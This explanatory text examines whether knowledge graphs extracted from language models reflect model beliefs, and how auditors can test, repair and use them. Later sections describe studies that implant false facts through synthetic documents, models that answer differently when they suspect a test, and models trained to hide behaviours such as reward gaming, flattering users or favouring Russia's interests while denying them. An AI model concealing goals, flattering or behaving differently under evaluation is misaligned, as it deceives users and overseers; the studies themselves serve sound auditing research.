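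If human raters reward truthful answers during further training, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and the states may then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can reward only what they themselves take to be true. Raters also reward helpfulness and brevity, so it is hard to tell which of these aims shaped a particular answer.

On this account, the Weiss triple could be a belief of a chatbot but not of the base model from which the chatbot was trained. Two conflicting triples from a base model may simply reflect contradictions among its training texts. In a model trained for truthfulness, the same conflict would be a fault, because the world it should describe contains no contradictions.

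### Beliefs as a way to predict answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave open what the internal states are and ask whether talk of beliefs helps to predict behaviour. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of deception, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some of which asked how likely something was and others what to do about it. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

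log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). A higher z always makes "yes" more likely, α shifts the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and β sets how sharply it switches.

To test this, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Replacing z with two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions, so one degree of belief per case was enough.

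The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models have beliefs. The results also apply less directly to extracted graphs, because z measures a judgement about the patient's details in the prompt, not a fact stored in the model's weights. They make it more reasonable to speak of beliefs in capable models, but they don't show that any particular edge in GPTKB is a belief.

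### Can one edge be tested alone?

Holism about meaning is the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends a holistic reading of language models, which represent words partly by how close they are to one another. The features found by sparse autoencoders suggest a rival reading, in which the meaning of "king" is built from parts such as masculine, royal and leader.

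Grindrod doubts that features are parts of this kind. In one small model, four features stand out for the word "growing" in an early sentence of *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to the ending "-ing", one to words that go with "I" or "me", and one to verbs about the body. The first captures nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the features hardly break that meaning into parts. Some autoencoders also have up to 34 million features, far more than there are words, so their features need not form a basic vocabulary.

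He is writing about the meaning of words, not belief. But if holism is right, the meaning of the edge "director" depends on what else the model connects with directors and clinics. Two models could both produce the Weiss triple, even if one treats a director as the person who hires the staff and the other treats the word as little more than a title. A test of the triple therefore has to include questions about neighbouring triples.

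### Seven tests of the Weiss triple

A single answer is not enough to show that a model believes a statement on any of these accounts. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and only the last needs access to the activations. Each test needs a control, such as the same question about Paul Brandt, an invented name that nobody has connected with the clinic.

| Test | What a pass suggests | What a failure suggests |
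|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The answer does not depend on one prompt | The first prompt shaped the answer, or the new wording is unclear |
| True or false | The model accepts the statement when somebody else makes it | The model was guessing, or it avoids such questions |
| Consequences | The model can reason from the statement | The statement stands alone, or the reasoning was too hard |
| Other languages | The statement is not tied to one language | The model can produce it only in some languages |
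| Counter-argument | The model keeps to the statement under pressure | The model held it weakly, or gives in to users generally |
| Use in a task | The statement guides behaviour without a direct question | The model only recites it, or did not need it for the task |
| Internal probe | The activations resemble those for true statements | The model represents it differently, or the probe is poor |

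One test is to reword the question. If a researcher asks who runs the Harbour Clinic, who its head is, and so on, and the model names Weiss in nine cases out of ten, the wording of the crawl's prompt is unlikely to have produced the name. The model could still be guessing, because a guess can be just as consistent.

A model's false statements may be less stable under rewording than its true ones. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested small models on pairs of questions with the same meaning. On one dataset, the two answers agreed 92% of the time when the model's original answer was right, but only 61% of the time when it was wrong. If newer models behave similarly, the false entries an auditor is looking for in an extracted graph are also the most likely to change when the question is reworded.

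**True or false.** The researcher now asks, "Is it the case that Anna Weiss directs the Harbour Clinic?" Hofweber and colleagues turn the answer to such a question into a strength of belief, or credence:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that agree with the statement p, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for replies that disagree. Evasive replies count toward neither total. If the model agrees with probability 0.72, disagrees with probability 0.08 and evades with probability 0.20, its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9.

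Whether the 0.9 for Weiss is a clear pass depends on the model's credence for Brandt. If that is 0.85, the model agrees with almost any plausible name, and the 0.9 is weak evidence that it believes Weiss is the director. If it is 0.3, the model clearly prefers Weiss. The two credences would still add up to 1.2, which is incoherent for a clinic with one director, but people are often incoherent in this way too. The formula also assumes that the model answers honestly, and Hofweber and colleagues say the formula fails for models that can lie.

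Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single direct request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The request was much less informative for weak models, which also gave different answers to equivalent decisions and often needed to be more certain before acting when the decision was presented as a bet.

**Consequences.** Suppose the model reliably gives Graz as the birthplace of Weiss, who directs the Harbour Clinic. The researcher asks where the clinic's director was born, without mentioning Weiss. The answer "Graz" is good evidence that the model can combine the triple with other information. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because some models hold two facts and still fail to combine them. Two-step questions about famous people show whether the model can combine facts this way at all.

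The test should run in both directions. Hase and colleagues used pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", where the first statement implies the second. When a model judged the first statement correctly, it also judged the second correctly 86% of the time. But when it rejected the second, it rejected the first only 17% of the time, although the implication requires it to. These models had around 100 million parameters, so the figures are dated, but they show that a model can pass one half of the test and fail the other.

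The researcher repeats the question in German and Turkish. This test is easy to pass because the name "Anna Weiss" looks the same in both languages, so a question about her birthplace or duties is a stricter check. If the model names her only in German, it may have learned about the clinic from German texts, and the edge can stay in the graph with a note of the language. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites work by Moore and colleagues, who found that recent models were reasonably consistent across rewordings and translations on simple factual topics, but less so on controversial ones.

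**Counter-argument.** Now a user insists that Weiss has never run the clinic. Sokol and colleagues studied such pressure with five propositions, including that the Earth is not flat and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each model went through five conversations per proposition, with 20 different challenges in each conversation. None of the challenges contained evidence about the proposition. Some were appeals to the user's friendship with the model, and others were arguments that a system trained on text cannot really know anything.

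Sokol and colleagues got every model to change its answer, though some of the newer models did so only in response to the arguments about knowledge and not the appeals to friendship. Their criterion was generous, because a change in one run in five was enough and suspending judgement counted as a change. The model may also have agreed with the user without any change in what it has stored.

If a user can talk a model out of 2 + 2 = 4, talking it out of the answer "Weiss" shows very little by itself. A more useful test compares how long the model defends "Weiss" with how long it defends a well-known fact and a name it has only just read in the prompt. Good evidence should also affect the answer differently from pressure. A model that still names Weiss after reading a notice of her resignation has not passed the test, because a belief should respond to evidence.

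One test is whether the model uses the statement in a task that doesn't ask for it directly. For example, the researcher asks for a letter to the head of the Harbour Clinic requesting medical records. If the letter begins "Dear Ms Weiss", the statement that she heads the clinic has influenced the model's behaviour. "Dear Director" is compatible with the model holding the triple or not, so the researcher should discard that result and choose a task that needs the name. A letter addressed to somebody else would conflict with the graph.

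A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations for statements known to be true or false. They then apply it to the sentence about Weiss and the one about Brandt. If it classifies only the first as true, the model's activations differ between the two sentences in roughly the way they differ between true and false statements. But the probe may be tracking something else, such as how familiar or plausible a sentence is. The result also doesn't show that the model uses this difference. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the model's output changes.

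The pattern of results matters more than the number of passes. A model that names Weiss under every wording but accepts Brandt just as readily is probably guessing. If it uses her name in the letter and answers the question about Graz but abandons that answer as soon as a user objects, it probably has the information and yields too easily. Even seven passes would not persuade Shanahan that the model believes the statement, but they would nearly settle the question on a predictive account like Smolin and Wilder's.

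### Graphs of connected beliefs

The question about Graz depends on how two statements are related, and a belief graph records such relations among many statements. Each node is a whole statement that the model accepts or rejects, rather than an entity such as a clinic or a person. Two early systems gave edges quite different meanings.

Hase and colleagues drew an edge from one claim to another if changing the model's verdict on the first also changed its verdict on the second. They adjusted the weights until the model reversed its verdict on one claim, checked its verdicts on all the others, and repeated this for each claim. With 10,444 claims from one dataset, they got 1.88 million edges, so each change altered about 180 other verdicts on average. With 8,642 claims from a second dataset, the average was about 1,100.

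The researchers could see no reason why particular claims were connected. If changing A changes B, and changing B changes C, then changing A should normally change C. This held 67% of the time in the first graph and 24% in the second. The incorrect verdicts were also the easiest to change. Some of these connections may exist only because adjusting the weights to change one verdict can also change unrelated ones. The edges therefore describe how the model responds to one kind of editing, and an auditor can't assume that the unedited model links the same claims.

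In *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), the edges stand for reasons. A program called REFLEX prompts a model for reasons why a possible answer might be true, then checks whether the model labels each reason true and whether it labels the reasons as supporting the answer. It repeats this for each of the reasons. In one example, the model labels as true both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with higher confidence in the statement about spiders. But it also labels as true that spiders do not give live birth. REFLEX searches for the set of changes that removes such conflicts with the smallest total penalty, and here it rejects the claim that spiders give live birth.

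Each statement has a confidence between 0 and 1, which is the penalty for reversing the model's verdict on it. Each rule also has a confidence, which is the penalty for breaking it. A standard solver finds the combination of verdicts with the lowest total penalty. Kassner and colleagues took the rules whose premises the system accepts and measured consistency as the share whose conclusion it also accepts. On three sets of science questions, the repair raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%. The share of correct answers hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on the first set, 74.0% to 75.0% on the second and 80.2% to 80.0% on the third.

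### A repair of three statements

The same method applied to the Harbour Clinic shows what a repair does to a record of the model. Suppose the model gives these verdicts, with invented confidences:

- A: "Anna Weiss is the director of the Harbour Clinic." True, 0.6.
- B: "The director of the Harbour Clinic is a doctor." True, 0.9.
- C: "Anna Weiss is a doctor." False, 0.8.

The model also labels as true, with confidence 0.95, the rule that A and B together imply C. These labels conflict, and any of four single changes would remove the conflict.

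| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reject A | 0.6 |
| Accept C | 0.8 |
| Reject B | 0.9 |
| Break the rule | 0.95 |

The solver rejects A, the statement that Weiss is the director, because this is the change with the lowest penalty. The three verdicts are now consistent: the director is a doctor, Weiss is not a doctor, and Weiss is not the director. But the repair reduced the number of the model's original verdicts that the graph matches from three to two. It did not change the model's weights, so anyone who later asks the model who directs the clinic will still get Weiss's name.

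The repair also doesn't necessarily make the graph more accurate. Suppose Weiss is both the clinic's director and a doctor. Then the model's only mistake was C, and the repair kept C and rejected a true statement to make the graph consistent, leaving one correct verdict out of three instead of two. Kassner and colleagues found similar failures. Their model assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are water reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the program changed a correct verdict about deltas to an incorrect one.

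The outcome can also depend on small differences in confidence. If the model's confidence in A were 0.85 instead of 0.6, the solver would accept C and keep Weiss as director. Since confidence can vary with the form of a question, two reasonable ways of measuring it could produce different repaired graphs from the same model.

Kassner and colleagues say that the repaired graph explains the answers of the whole system, including the solver, and make no claim about the reasoning inside the language model. The repair may help someone who needs answers from that system, but someone who wants to know what the model believes needs the unrepaired graph, because only that graph records the conflict between A, B and C.

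### Facts that researchers implanted

All of these tests would be easier to trust if researchers could try them on a statement whose history they know. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created such cases by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The facts fell into four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025;
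- false claims about earlier events, which contradict the training data but not basic knowledge of the world;
- technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods of implanting a false fact. The first was to state the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The second, AlphaEdit, alters selected weights to replace one fact with another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, used a language model to write articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the false fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama further on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

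Their tests resemble those for the Weiss triple. One implanted false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They checked whether a model used it by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told models that somebody had trained them on something false, asked them to find errors in a text containing the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

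The prompted models used most of the false facts in tasks and in indirect reasoning, so they would have passed several of the tests above, but they often abandoned the facts under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. The models trained on documents used their facts widely and usually defended them, sometimes trying to convince Claude that it was wrong. In a separate trial with six facts and Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning hardly reduced the model's acceptance of the facts.

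The egregious facts were the main exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A crawl might extract either the false law or the true one from this model, depending on whether its prompt is more like a physics problem or a request for criticism. Listing either law as the model's belief without the circumstances in which it appears would be misleading.

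Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. For both the trained and the prompted models, the probe mostly classified the implanted version as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious facts. Yet the prompted models abandoned the same facts under pressure, so a statement can pass such a probe without being a robust belief of the model.

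They also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics without any implanting, and trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the remaining one. It classified most of the false facts as false. Among those implanted through documents, it missed all the facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeds, the model may not disbelieve the fact. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected this difference.

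Researchers in these experiments know which statement they trained into the model and how it answered before that training. They have no independent record of the model's beliefs, and they define depth of belief by the same tests that measure it. The experiments are still valuable because they show which tests distinguish a fact the model has learned from one it has only read in a prompt. The same technique could help check a crawl if a researcher implanted a fact about an obscure clinic and then looked for it in the resulting graph.

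### Knowledge that never reaches the answers

The tests so far start from a statement the model produced. A crawl can also miss knowledge that the model encodes but does not state in its output. In 2025, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues proposed a way to measure such hidden knowledge. For a given question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. Knowledge is hidden to the extent that the share is higher with the probe than with the output probabilities.

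Suppose Weiss is the director, and the researcher compares her with four wrong names. The output probabilities rank her above two of them, for a share of 0.5. The probe, which looks inside the model, ranks her above all four, for a share of 1. Gekhman and colleagues found such gaps in the open models they tested. In some cases a model ranked the right answer first internally but never produced it, however often they asked.

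A graph made from answers will lack the Weiss triple in such a case, even after many crawls. Accounts of belief differ on whether the graph is then missing one of the model's beliefs. An account like Smolin and Wilder's gives no reason to call the information a belief if it never affects what the model does, because treating it as one predicts nothing. Hofweber and colleagues could still count it as a belief if training had given the internal state the function of being true. The probe also needs checking, because it learns from labelled examples and may draw distinctions that the model never uses.

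A model may omit some statements because of how it is asked. A request for 50 triples in a fixed format looks like an examination, and a model that recognises it as one may answer differently than it would in ordinary use. Repeating the crawl would not reveal this, since every repetition looks like the same examination. Slocum and colleagues' warning about false training tests for this openly, and the models trained on documents changed their answers only slightly in response. That result does not show what a model would do if it merely suspected a test. To find out, a researcher can hide the question in an everyday request, such as the letter to the clinic, and compare the name in the letter with the name in the graph.

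### The model or the character it plays?

Answers also vary with the persona that a prompt assigns. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two psychological surveys about the nature of the world and of people. They then repeated the surveys with a one-sentence prompt telling each model that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. Answers to the general survey, on matters such as whether the world is good and safe, hardly changed under the first three personas. Answers to the more detailed survey changed more, and most of all under the fourth persona. Answers given as the philosopher leaned towards a spiritual view of reality, and those given as the ordinary tax accountant leaned towards hierarchical authority. Under both accountant personas, answers leaned towards a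 human-centred view of nature. A longer prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions in the detailed survey.

These surveys are about outlook, and a persona may have much less influence on a model's answer about who directs a clinic. But an extracted graph can also contain judgements, such as the triples about historical significance in the first edition of GPTKB. Asking the model for the same triples under several personas would show which ones change. A triple that appears under all of them is more likely to be the model's own belief than one that appears only when the model plays a tax evader, which is better treated as part of that role.

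The ordinary assistant is also a persona, produced by further training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with the version Meta trained as an assistant. The base version rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, and the assistant rated it significantly lower on all three. A graph extracted from the assistant could therefore misdescribe the base model. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" only for what helps to explain and predict a model's behaviour, and suggest the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for readers who think "belief" is too strong.

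A belief may even belong to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers from a different line of reasoning usually still had some predictive value, so the conversations shared something that came from the model's weights.

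The conditions of the crawl are part of each entry in an extracted graph. "GPT-5.1 believes that Weiss directs the clinic" is a claim about every conversation with that model. A crawl supports only the narrower claim that GPT-5.1, acting as an assistant, named her as the director in answer to one prompt in one language. Each test that the triple passes under other conditions supports a slightly broader claim.

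## Using an extracted graph in a safety audit

An extracted graph lets an auditor search millions of a model's statements with one query. The prompt, the crawl and the assembly software all shape those statements, so a query produces leads that the auditor still has to check on the model. An audit can proceed in six steps:

1. State the question in a form that evidence could answer. "Does the model hold home addresses of private individuals?" qualifies, but "Is the model's knowledge safe?" does not.
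2. Choose the scope: the seeds, the languages, the personas and the number of steps from the seed.
3. Extract the graph several times with the same settings, and record which subjects each run asked about.
4. Query the graph. For every count, also count how many entries could have had the property.
5. Retest each flagged statement on the model, in new wordings and alongside invented controls.
6. Report what the extraction did not cover.

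An auditor can browse a graph for odd patterns and then turn each one into a question for the model, so the audit can still begin without a prior hypothesis, as *Epistemic Twins* proposes. For instance, Ghosh and colleagues noticed that the years 1753 and 1758 occur 2,934 and 4,233 times in GPTKB v1.5, far more often than the years around them. Most of these triples give the year a plant or animal was first described. The pattern is harmless, because Carl Linnaeus published the founding works of botanical and zoological naming in those two years, but hardly anybody would have thought to test for it.

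Their audit consists mostly of queries of the graph. The graph comes from a single run, and they retested little on GPT-4.1 beyond the 100 missing spouse triples. Their figures therefore describe the graph well, but it is less certain how well they describe GPT-4.1.

### People, places, parties and dates

Hu and colleagues list the most common classes in GPTKB v1.5 with a short SPARQL query, much like this one:

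```
SELECT ?class (COUNT(?member) AS ?size)
WHERE { ?member gptkbp:instanceOf ?class }
GROUP BY ?class
ORDER BY DESC(?size)
```

It counts the triples that assign subjects to each class and sorts the classes by size. "Person" and "human" together have about 1.2 million members. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of people GPT-4.1 has information about, but some of the entries should not count. The graph links 112,000 subjects, many of them people, to 124,000 alternative names that have their own entries, so one person can be counted more than once. An automated check of GPTKB v1.5 also found no support on the web for the existence of 11.3% of its subjects.

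The skew towards the United States also appears in the graph's cities and companies, where 32% of the 63,000 cities and 22% of the 73,000 companies are American. Chinese people account for about 1% of the nationalities in the graph but 17.6% of the world's population. The crawl used English prompts, and the Babylon experiments showed how much the language of the prompt can change a graph. A crawl in Chinese would help show how much of the skew comes from the prompt language.

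To test for political bias, Ghosh and colleagues compared how often members of each party have favourable triples, such as awards, and unfavourable ones, such as convictions. The graph has 11,781 membership triples for US Democrats and 9,452 for Republicans. Favourable triples are almost equally common, at 0.359 per Democrat and 0.361 per Republican. Unfavourable ones are rare, at 0.0042 per Democrat and 0.0056 per Republican. If each politician has one membership triple, these rates mean only about 50 unfavourable triples per party, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also depends on which relations count as favourable, and it would miss bias in the wording of the triples.

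The dates in GPT-4.1's extracted graph roughly indicate when its training data end. Ghosh and colleagues collected 2.7 million triples whose relation contains "year" or "date" and whose object they could read as a date. The number per year peaks at 2020 and drops sharply around 1 June 2024, the cutoff OpenAI gives. Of the triples about deaths, 232 are dated 2024, with fewer than 20 in June and the following months. An auditor could use this pattern to check a developer's stated cutoff, but an estimate from the decline alone might be too early. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model will have seen relatively little about the last months before its cutoff.

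### Does GPT-4.1 know more women than men?

Ghosh and colleagues claim that ChatGPT was wrong to say it knows more males than females. They base this on the female-to-male ratio of 1.16 in GPTKB v1.5, which has 196,000 triples with the gender "female" and 168,000 with "male". These totals include fictional characters, whose ratio is 0.68. The ratio is 1.31 in the class "person" but 0.88 in the class "human", although both classes are supposed to contain people.

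The next step is to find out how many people have a stated gender at all. A query for this could look as follows:

```
SELECT ?class (COUNT(DISTINCT ?s) AS ?people)
              (COUNT(DISTINCT ?g) AS ?withGender)
WHERE {
  ?s gptkbp:instanceOf ?class .
  FILTER(?class IN (gptkb:person, gptkb:human))
  OPTIONAL { ?s gptkbp:gender ?v . BIND(?s AS ?g) }
}
GROUP BY ?class
```

Ghosh and colleagues found a gender for 270,694 of the 1,200,692 people, or about 22%, leaving about 930,000 without one. At the ratio most favourable to their claim, 1.31 women for every man, the people with a stated gender would include about 153,500 women and 117,200 men. The graph would then contain more men than women if more than 52% of the other 930,000 are men.

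The figures for politicians suggest this is likely. Among politicians in the graph with a recorded gender, there are 3.12 women for every man, although most politicians, past and present, are men. GPT-4.1 probably includes gender more often when a politician is a woman. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to developers' efforts to reduce gender bias. They also observe that the graph tends to include gender only when it is relevant to why someone is notable, which alone could produce the surplus.

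A researcher could settle this by looking up a random sample of 400 people with no stated gender, which would give a result accurate to within about five percentage points. ChatGPT's answer may well be correct, but only about ChatGPT, which may not have been running GPT-4.1 at the time.

### Most flags may be false alarms

An auditor looking for rare content will get many false alarms, even from a query that is seldom wrong. Suppose that 1 triple in 10,000 is a real finding and the query flags all of them. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 1 triple in 1,000, because of a bad merge, a guess by the model or a misleading relation name. These rates are invented. In a million triples, the query then produces 100 real flags and about 1,000 spurious ones, so the share of real flags is

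100 / (100 + 1,000) = 1/11, or about 9%.

About ten of every eleven flags are spurious. A graph the size of GPTKB v1.5, with 100 million triples, would produce 110,000 flags. Asking ten test questions about each flag would take 1.1 million requests, about as many as Hu and colleagues needed to collect all the facts in GPTKB 2.0.

Retesting can remove most of the spurious flags. If 90% of the real flags and 5% of the spurious ones pass, 90 real and 50 spurious flags remain from the million triples, so 64% are real. A second round with the same pass rates would raise this to 97%, but only if the errors in the two rounds are independent. They often won't be, because a model may guess the same name every time, and a spurious flag based on that guess can pass both rounds.

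Narrowing the graph's scope can help as much as retesting. In a graph of 10,000 triples about one sensitive topic, 1 triple in 100 might be a real finding. The same query would then return 100 real findings and about 10 spurious ones.

When a flag fails the retest, the auditor needs to know where it came from. GPTKB v1.5 records each entity's distance from the seed and the entity that led to it. In GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues also let users view all the paths from the seed to a fact. If the flag came from a bad merge, other triples affected by the same merge are suspect too.

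### Private and hazardous knowledge

To look for sensitive data, Ghosh and colleagues searched GPTKB v1.5 for relations whose names contain words such as "religion" or "address". These are some of their counts:

| Type of information | Subjects with such a triple |
|---|---|
| Religion | 81,675 |
| Ethnicity | 49,799 |
| Sexual orientation | 4,594 |
| Net worth | 2,253 |
| Disability | 1,273 |
| Phone number | 2 |
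| Email address | 1 |
| Home address or income | 0 |

They found that such details mostly concern people known for them, such as bishops, Paralympic athletes and campaigners for gay rights. No triples about children under ten raised concerns. They conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge is "virtually without any sensitive content", but say their analysis offers no formal privacy guarantee.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A search by relation name would miss a home address stored under "residence". The crawl also reaches people through triples about other subjects, so it favours well-known people, while a privacy audit is mostly about people who are not well known. A false claim about somebody's sexual orientation can also be as harmful as a true one. The automated judge rated 19.3% of triples about people false. If that rate applies to the 4,594 people with a stated sexual orientation,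 nearly 900 of those entries are wrong.

A person who wants a model to forget them needs a more targeted search. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover. Since each request names a person, the auditor can ask the model about that person directly. But a model can also infer private facts it has never stored, and an extracted graph would not contain them. Staufer cites a 2023 study by Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

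GPTKB v1.5 provides little evidence either way about hazardous knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues found a few relations about military bases and deployments, all containing public information. In a sample of 1,000 entities, they placed 60% under humanities, 23.8% under arts and 0.2%, or two entities, under science. An auditor interested in dangerous chemistry would need a separate crawl with chemical seeds. Even then, the triples might name an ingredient and its use but omit the order of the steps, the quantities and the practical judgement needed to carry out a procedure. The model may also refuse to answer, leaving a gap in the graph where the auditor most needs information.

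### Comparing a model before and after training

Comparing graphs extracted before and after further training could show what the training changed, but no published study appears to compare whole extracted graphs in this way. One obstacle is that runs of the same model vary. In the Babylon crawls, about 36% of one run's triples recurred in another, so a simple comparison would list about 64% as lost even if the training had changed nothing. It would be better to pool the triples from several runs of both versions and ask both versions about every triple.

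Existing studies start with facts the researchers have chosen. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) follows individual facts through fine-tuning and measures how quickly a model learns new ones and loses old ones. Other studies examine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested whether a forgotten fact could still be inferred from what a model retained. They chose 200 facts each for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and applied five unlearning methods. For each fact, they extracted a small graph of related triples, up to three steps long, by asking the model to label candidate triples "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept a triple if the model chose "Yes" and the entropy of its answer, a measure of uncertainty, was at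 most 1. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely.

One unlearning target was the triple (B+H Architects, created, Brookfield Place (Toronto)). Unlearning raised its entropy from 0.252 to 1.127, so a test of this fact alone would count it as forgotten. But two related triples stayed below the entropy limit for forgetting. They state that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.441). OpenAI's o4-mini could still infer the target from these two triples.

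Wei and colleagues had o4-mini rate from 0 to 5 how easily each target could be inferred, and measured success as the average of

(rating before − rating after) / rating before.

For example, if a rating drops from 5 to 1, the success score is 0.8. Including the related triples lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings. For one method applied to Llama, it fell from 0.959 to 0.658. That method also did a lot of damage, leaving only 14.5% of Llama's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged.

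These results show what a capable reader could infer from the retained triples, but Llama or Qwen might not make the same inference. The Brookfield inference is loose, since a firm can be known for its work with a company without having designed all of its buildings. The method also could not find related facts outside YAGO, the existing knowledge graph that supplied the candidates.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, used such graphs to decide which facts to remove besides the target. Even if a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it can infer this from the fact that Arthur is the father of both. Removing the fact that Arthur is Ron's father breaks this path, so the fact that he is Ginny's father can stay. Their program gives each fact a weight, which is higher if the model is more confident about the fact, and looks for the set with the lowest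 total weight whose removal breaks every known path.

With one unlearning method on Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, removing all the supporting facts raised the forgetting score from 0.387 to 0.999. But the share of neighbouring answers that stayed the same fell from 92.6% to 19.6%. Removing only the set of supporting facts that was easiest to remove gave a score of 0.583 and left 84.4% of those answers unchanged.

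*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning causes substantial losses of knowledge adjacent to the unlearned material, and that standard benchmarks do not detect these losses. Open extraction could help find them, since an auditor may not know in advance which neighbouring facts a model will lose. *GONE* (2026) uses knowledge graphs to test unlearning and includes a score for how well connected the remaining knowledge is.

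### Planted false facts

A planted false fact is hard to spot in a general graph. Hu and colleagues report a 19.5% error rate for GPTKB v1.5, which was extracted from GPT-4.1. At that rate, the graph has about 19.5 million false triples. If somebody had planted a falsehood in GPT-4.1 and it appeared in ten triples, those ten might look no different from the other false ones.

Comparing models could narrow the search for tampering. The GPTKB website shows five models' answers about 100 entities side by side, with an automated verdict on each triple. For the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a GPT model gave 40 triples and a Llama model 14, and both gave a birth date that differs from Wikipedia's. An error shared by models from different companies is more likely to come from training texts they have in common than from tampering with one model. An error in only one model is more worth checking,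 although most such errors will be ordinary mistakes.

The best comparison would be with an unmodified version of the same model. A researcher could implant facts as Slocum and colleagues did, give an auditor both versions without revealing the facts, and count how many the auditor finds.

### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Many safety audits look for things that triples represent poorly. A model's goals appear in its behaviour, and a skill such as writing malware appears only when somebody asks the model to use it. A plain triple has no "if" with which to express conditional behaviour. Deception is a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it tells people, so a deceptive model would produce the triple (Model X, goal, helping users) just as an honest one could.

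Researchers study these problems by training models to hide something and having auditors look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective related to gaming its training rewards, and three teams found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *AuditBench* to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to the behaviour.

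An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
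| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods need no access to the model's activations, and they worked well only when a second model wrote many different prompts. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent therefore tested how the model treats people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

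Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the auditing agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Features about regulation and governance led the agent to ask about AI policy.

None of the tools was an extracted graph, so it is unknown how well one would have done. It might work on the models trained on documents, where text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Those documents describe the behaviour of PRISM-4, a fictional model whose role the trained model plays, so a crawl that starts from PRISM-4 could return a triple describing that behaviour.

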